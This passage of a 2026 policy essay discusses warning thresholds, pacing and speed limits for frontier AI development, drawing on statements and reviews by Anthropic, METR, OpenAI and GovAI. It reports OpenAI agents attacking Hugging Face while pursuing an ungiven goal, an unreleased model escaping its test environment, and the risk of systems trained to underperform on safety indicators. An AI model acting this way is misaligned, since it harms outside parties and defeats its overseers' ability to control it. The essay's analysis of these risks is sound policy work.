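The same factor determines how early people have to act. If they need 18 months to respond and the doubling time is 4 months, they have to start when the ability is at about a twenty-third of the dangerous level, when most people will find the evidence weak. If they have already agreed on a response that takes 3 months to carry out, they can wait until the ability reaches about 60 per cent of that level. These figures are only a guide, because a system that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as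 dangerous, and growth could slow or speed up.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. The American Congress was an example in September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, the House of Representatives had one week left before a break lasting until after the November elections. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, said that lawmakers can't rush AI legislation.

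Johnson has a point, since hurried laws are often bad. But Congress could debate a response at its usual speed and pass a law that takes effect only when an agreed measurement reaches an agreed level.

### Five decisions to make in advance

A warning threshold is a level of an indicator, agreed in advance, that triggers a set response. People setting one up have to choose the indicator, decide who measures it, set the level, agree on the response and rehearse it.

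A good indicator rises before the danger arrives and has room to keep rising, so a test that the best systems almost pass is a poor indicator. Using several indicators also makes it harder for a company to look safe by training its systems to do badly on one of them.

People who agree on a threshold and the data can still disagree about whether to act, so setting the level includes deciding what to do when the measurement is uncertain. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the best estimate is 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the figures METR reported for Anthropic. If the rule is to act only once researchers have shown that the pace has doubled, there is no response yet, because the interval extends well below 2. If the rule is to act unless researchers can rule out a doubling, the response begins at once.

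The people who take the measurement need access to the company's data but should not gain or lose from the result. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside the company and see roughly what employees see. Banks already have supervisors of this kind.

A response, such as stopping certain training runs for 60 days, should be specific enough for staff to carry out on the day the warning sign appears. It also needs a condition for ending. Without one, a company could resume training as soon as the pause became expensive, or a regulator could keep the pause in force indefinitely.

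Rehearsals show how long all this takes. OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A drill in which staff must find and stop a misbehaving system could reveal such a delay before a real incident. WLRN describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems. Regular drills would show whether the switch worked and whether anyone on duty had the authority to use it.

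### Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a warning threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI research, which the company has judged by whether the pace of research has doubled. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that this had not happened yet.

Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on what is being measured. It could be the overall rate at which the models improve, whatever the reason, or only the increase due to AI's help. By METR's estimates, Anthropic had roughly reached the threshold on the overall rate. AI's help had raised that rate from 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, a factor of only 1.67. The old rate comes from 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI, so a comparison with research done entirely without AI would give a higher figure.

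In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The true figure could have been 2, so the estimate couldn't show that the company was still below the threshold.

In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. These findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying it looked to her, from METR's research and Anthropic's policy, as if the company had crossed the threshold.

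Anthropic did not say whether it agreed. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said only that the company's promised analysis would cover where Anthropic stood against its policy. So Anthropic set the threshold, held the data and would also judge whether it had crossed that threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning, writing in a review of an earlier risk report that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

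### What governments would need

Governments should be able to see what is happening for themselves rather than rely on companies to judge themselves by their own thresholds. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, sets out what governments should prepare. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter are the lead authors, and their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI research. Automating this research could add the equivalent of millions more.

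Their first priority is visibility. Governments would place auditors inside the leading companies and require regular reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast its abilities are improving and how the company divides its research spending. Companies would also have to report whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Unlike most indicators, which measure what AI can do, this one measures how much decision-making people have handed over to it.

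Their second is the ability to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion. The measures include safety requirements for continuing development, a limit on how fast AI abilities grow, and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Automated research would run on networks with no outside connection. Countries would share information about incidents and develop tools for verifying an agreement before they needed one. They would also make clear how they would respond to one another during an intelligence explosion, so that a misunderstanding did not lead to war.

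The third is preparing society for the effects. People, courts and legislatures would need ways to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Governments would write emergency plans for major cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass unemployment, international crises and the loss of control over an AI system.

Reporting on the pace of progress probably has to come first, since nobody can enforce a limit on that pace without measuring it. Reporting is also fairly cheap and easy to stop. Powers to halt research need more care, because whoever holds them could use them to help a favoured company.

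### From a letter to proposed laws

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI systems. Employees of AI companies called for it in an open letter in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive did the same on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

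Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute proposed one, because the models were too weak to behave deceptively or act on their own. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 researchers had systems that misbehaved, so he expected an extra year or two of safety research to be very useful.

He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first of these. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they agreed with him, though agreeing required little of them.

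On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

Paul Christiano made a more alarming case in a series of public lectures in November. He said there was a high risk of AI systems taking power from people within three years, and that the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He admitted that he had no model or comparable past events to base this estimate on. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but was speaking for himself. His argument for slowing down immediately is that companies and governments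 don't yet have the security and institutions they would need to slow down later, when it would matter most.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into five principles for a law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Independent testers would examine the models, with power for the authorities to block dangerous ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
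- A speed limit would prevent recursive self-improvement without any human involvement.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. As a first step, Anthropic imposed a 14-day wait on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could lengthen over time.

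A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because they think people might lose control even of a system that shares their values. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first, it would mostly have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

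OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that typically gives the next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. The measure doesn't rely on a set of test questions that could run out. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Pachocki himself considers perplexity hard to compare between companies.

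One reason is that companies cut text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If one cuts the passage into 100 pieces, its perplexity is 8. If the other cuts it into 150, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the passage no better. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from training models to reason step by step, which has been one of the main sources of progress since 2024.

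The two proposals differ most in who decides. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on standards. OpenAI's essay has an indicator and the beginning of a response, but Diario TI points out that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it and what would happen if one did not.

### What a waiting period would change

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at an offer to wait 14 days. He imagines that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations to reach a decisive level, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

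The length of the wait matters more as AI research gets faster. Suppose the first of six generations takes 6 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Together, the six take about 12 months. If the company must wait after each generation before starting the next, the total rises to about 15 months with a 14-day wait, 24 months with a 60-day wait and 30 months with a 90-day wait. A fixed wait also sets a minimum time per generation. However good its AI researchers became, a company could go through at most four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

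These are the largest delays the rule could cause, because the company could keep using its previous model during the wait and could find improvements that don't require a new one. Anthropic's version exempts safety and security research, which is sensible but lets the company decide which research qualifies.

Some critics want much more than Amodei proposes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, who says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't approve models one by one when nobody knows how to determine what a model might do. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that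 would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. A ban avoids choosing the right number of days, but lawmakers would still have to define superintelligence and find a way to detect it.

### The case against pacing

President Trump rejected Amodei's first essay within two days. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. According to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), he said the United States would not put on the brakes.

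A rule that slows every company equally need not bankrupt any of them, which answers Trump's question. But it may also protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes this objection in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), arguing that the big companies can afford lawyers to shape the rules and would then shut out new competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. Courts that can review these officials' decisions would reduce the danger of misuse, but an agency that acts within days will sometimes act before any court can.

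Mark Zuckerberg thinks companies can handle the problem individually. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and gave Meta's delay of its Muse model as an example. Leaving the decision to each company works as long as every company with a dangerous model delays it, but a company that would lose customers to a less careful rival has a reason to release its model anyway.

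Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also opposed the slowdown, The Indian Express notes. Nvidia earns most of its money from data centres, so he has an interest in rapid growth, though this doesn't make him wrong. When he testified before Congress, he mostly said that he did not know or could not recall, according to accounts that thezvi passes on.

Competition with China is the most serious objection to slowing down alone. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not wait too, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. In the example with six generations, 90-day waits would add up to 18 months, more than the whole lead.

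Amodei proposes combining pacing with stricter chip export controls, which would slow China as well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and doubts that China would go far beyond the point where the Americans stopped. Both claims are hard to test in advance. They make short pauses look acceptable, but a long unilateral pause would still be risky, which is a reason to work on ways to verify an agreement before anyone needs one.

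Opponents also object that a slowdown would postpone cures and discoveries. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, does not deny this. If Smith is right that slower progress only delays an intelligence explosion, the value of slowing down depends entirely on what people do with the extra time.

### How agreed responses fail

A company can drop a commitment before it has to honour it. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company rewrote this policy in February 2026 so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful competitor. But the leading companies are rarely more than a few months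 apart, so the condition for pausing may seldom be met.

Outsiders can detect this kind of failure by comparing each version of a policy with the last. They could also ask companies to wait six months before a weaker rule takes effect. A company might then cross the threshold it wanted to move while the old rule still applied. Outsiders can also check what a company lobbies for. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote on X, in a post reprinted by Common Dreams, that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic danger. He said he would change his mind about the company if it backed a strong bill of the kind Amodei describes.

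An indicator can also reach its ceiling. The forum post *wunan's shortform* quotes a commentator who noticed that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to their maximum. The company also reported that the median estimate among its heaviest users was that AI had doubled their productivity. wunan did not believe that figure, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Once tests stop distinguishing between models, such opinions are often the only evidence left. To avoid this, a company or regulator has to prepare harder tests while the old ones still work.

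Another problem is that the public can't check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed so much from the assessment, which originally ran to about 100 pages. thezvi adds that the companies have not given their embedded evaluators the same full access as employees, because they want to protect trade secrets. A regulator or a committee of Congress could read the full assessment without making those secrets public, and thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to demand it.

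Finally, rivals may not follow. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned late in 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that the industry had to change course. Common Dreams reports that the statistician Will Fithian noticed Wang did not say Meta would slow down. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

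### Whether companies slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some work in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that one kind of training stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

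Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. It also found the same delay in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The filing makes the delay more credible, since a false statement to investors can lead to lawsuits. It also shows that Anthropic chose the delay before METR published its findings, and so not in response to them.

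| Action in 2026 | Length | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | February to June | Release date |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Company statements |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September | Company statements |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Company statements, including the prospectus |
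| Anthropic bars new models from capability research | 14 days for each model | Company statement |

The companies kept releasing new models despite these delays. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. By early December OpenAI's latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can release a finished model while it slows work on the next one, so the pauses may still have slowed development, but customers would hardly have noticed them.

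The pauses were also short compared with the acceleration that prompted them. If Anthropic's models improve at twice the old rate but all progress stops for six weeks, they still improve about 1.8 times as much in a year as they would have at the old rate without a pause. METR's data end in October, before the delay to pretraining could have had any effect. OpenAI has begun publishing the perplexity of its models over time. A real slowdown at OpenAI should eventually flatten that curve, but outsiders can't yet check the numbers.
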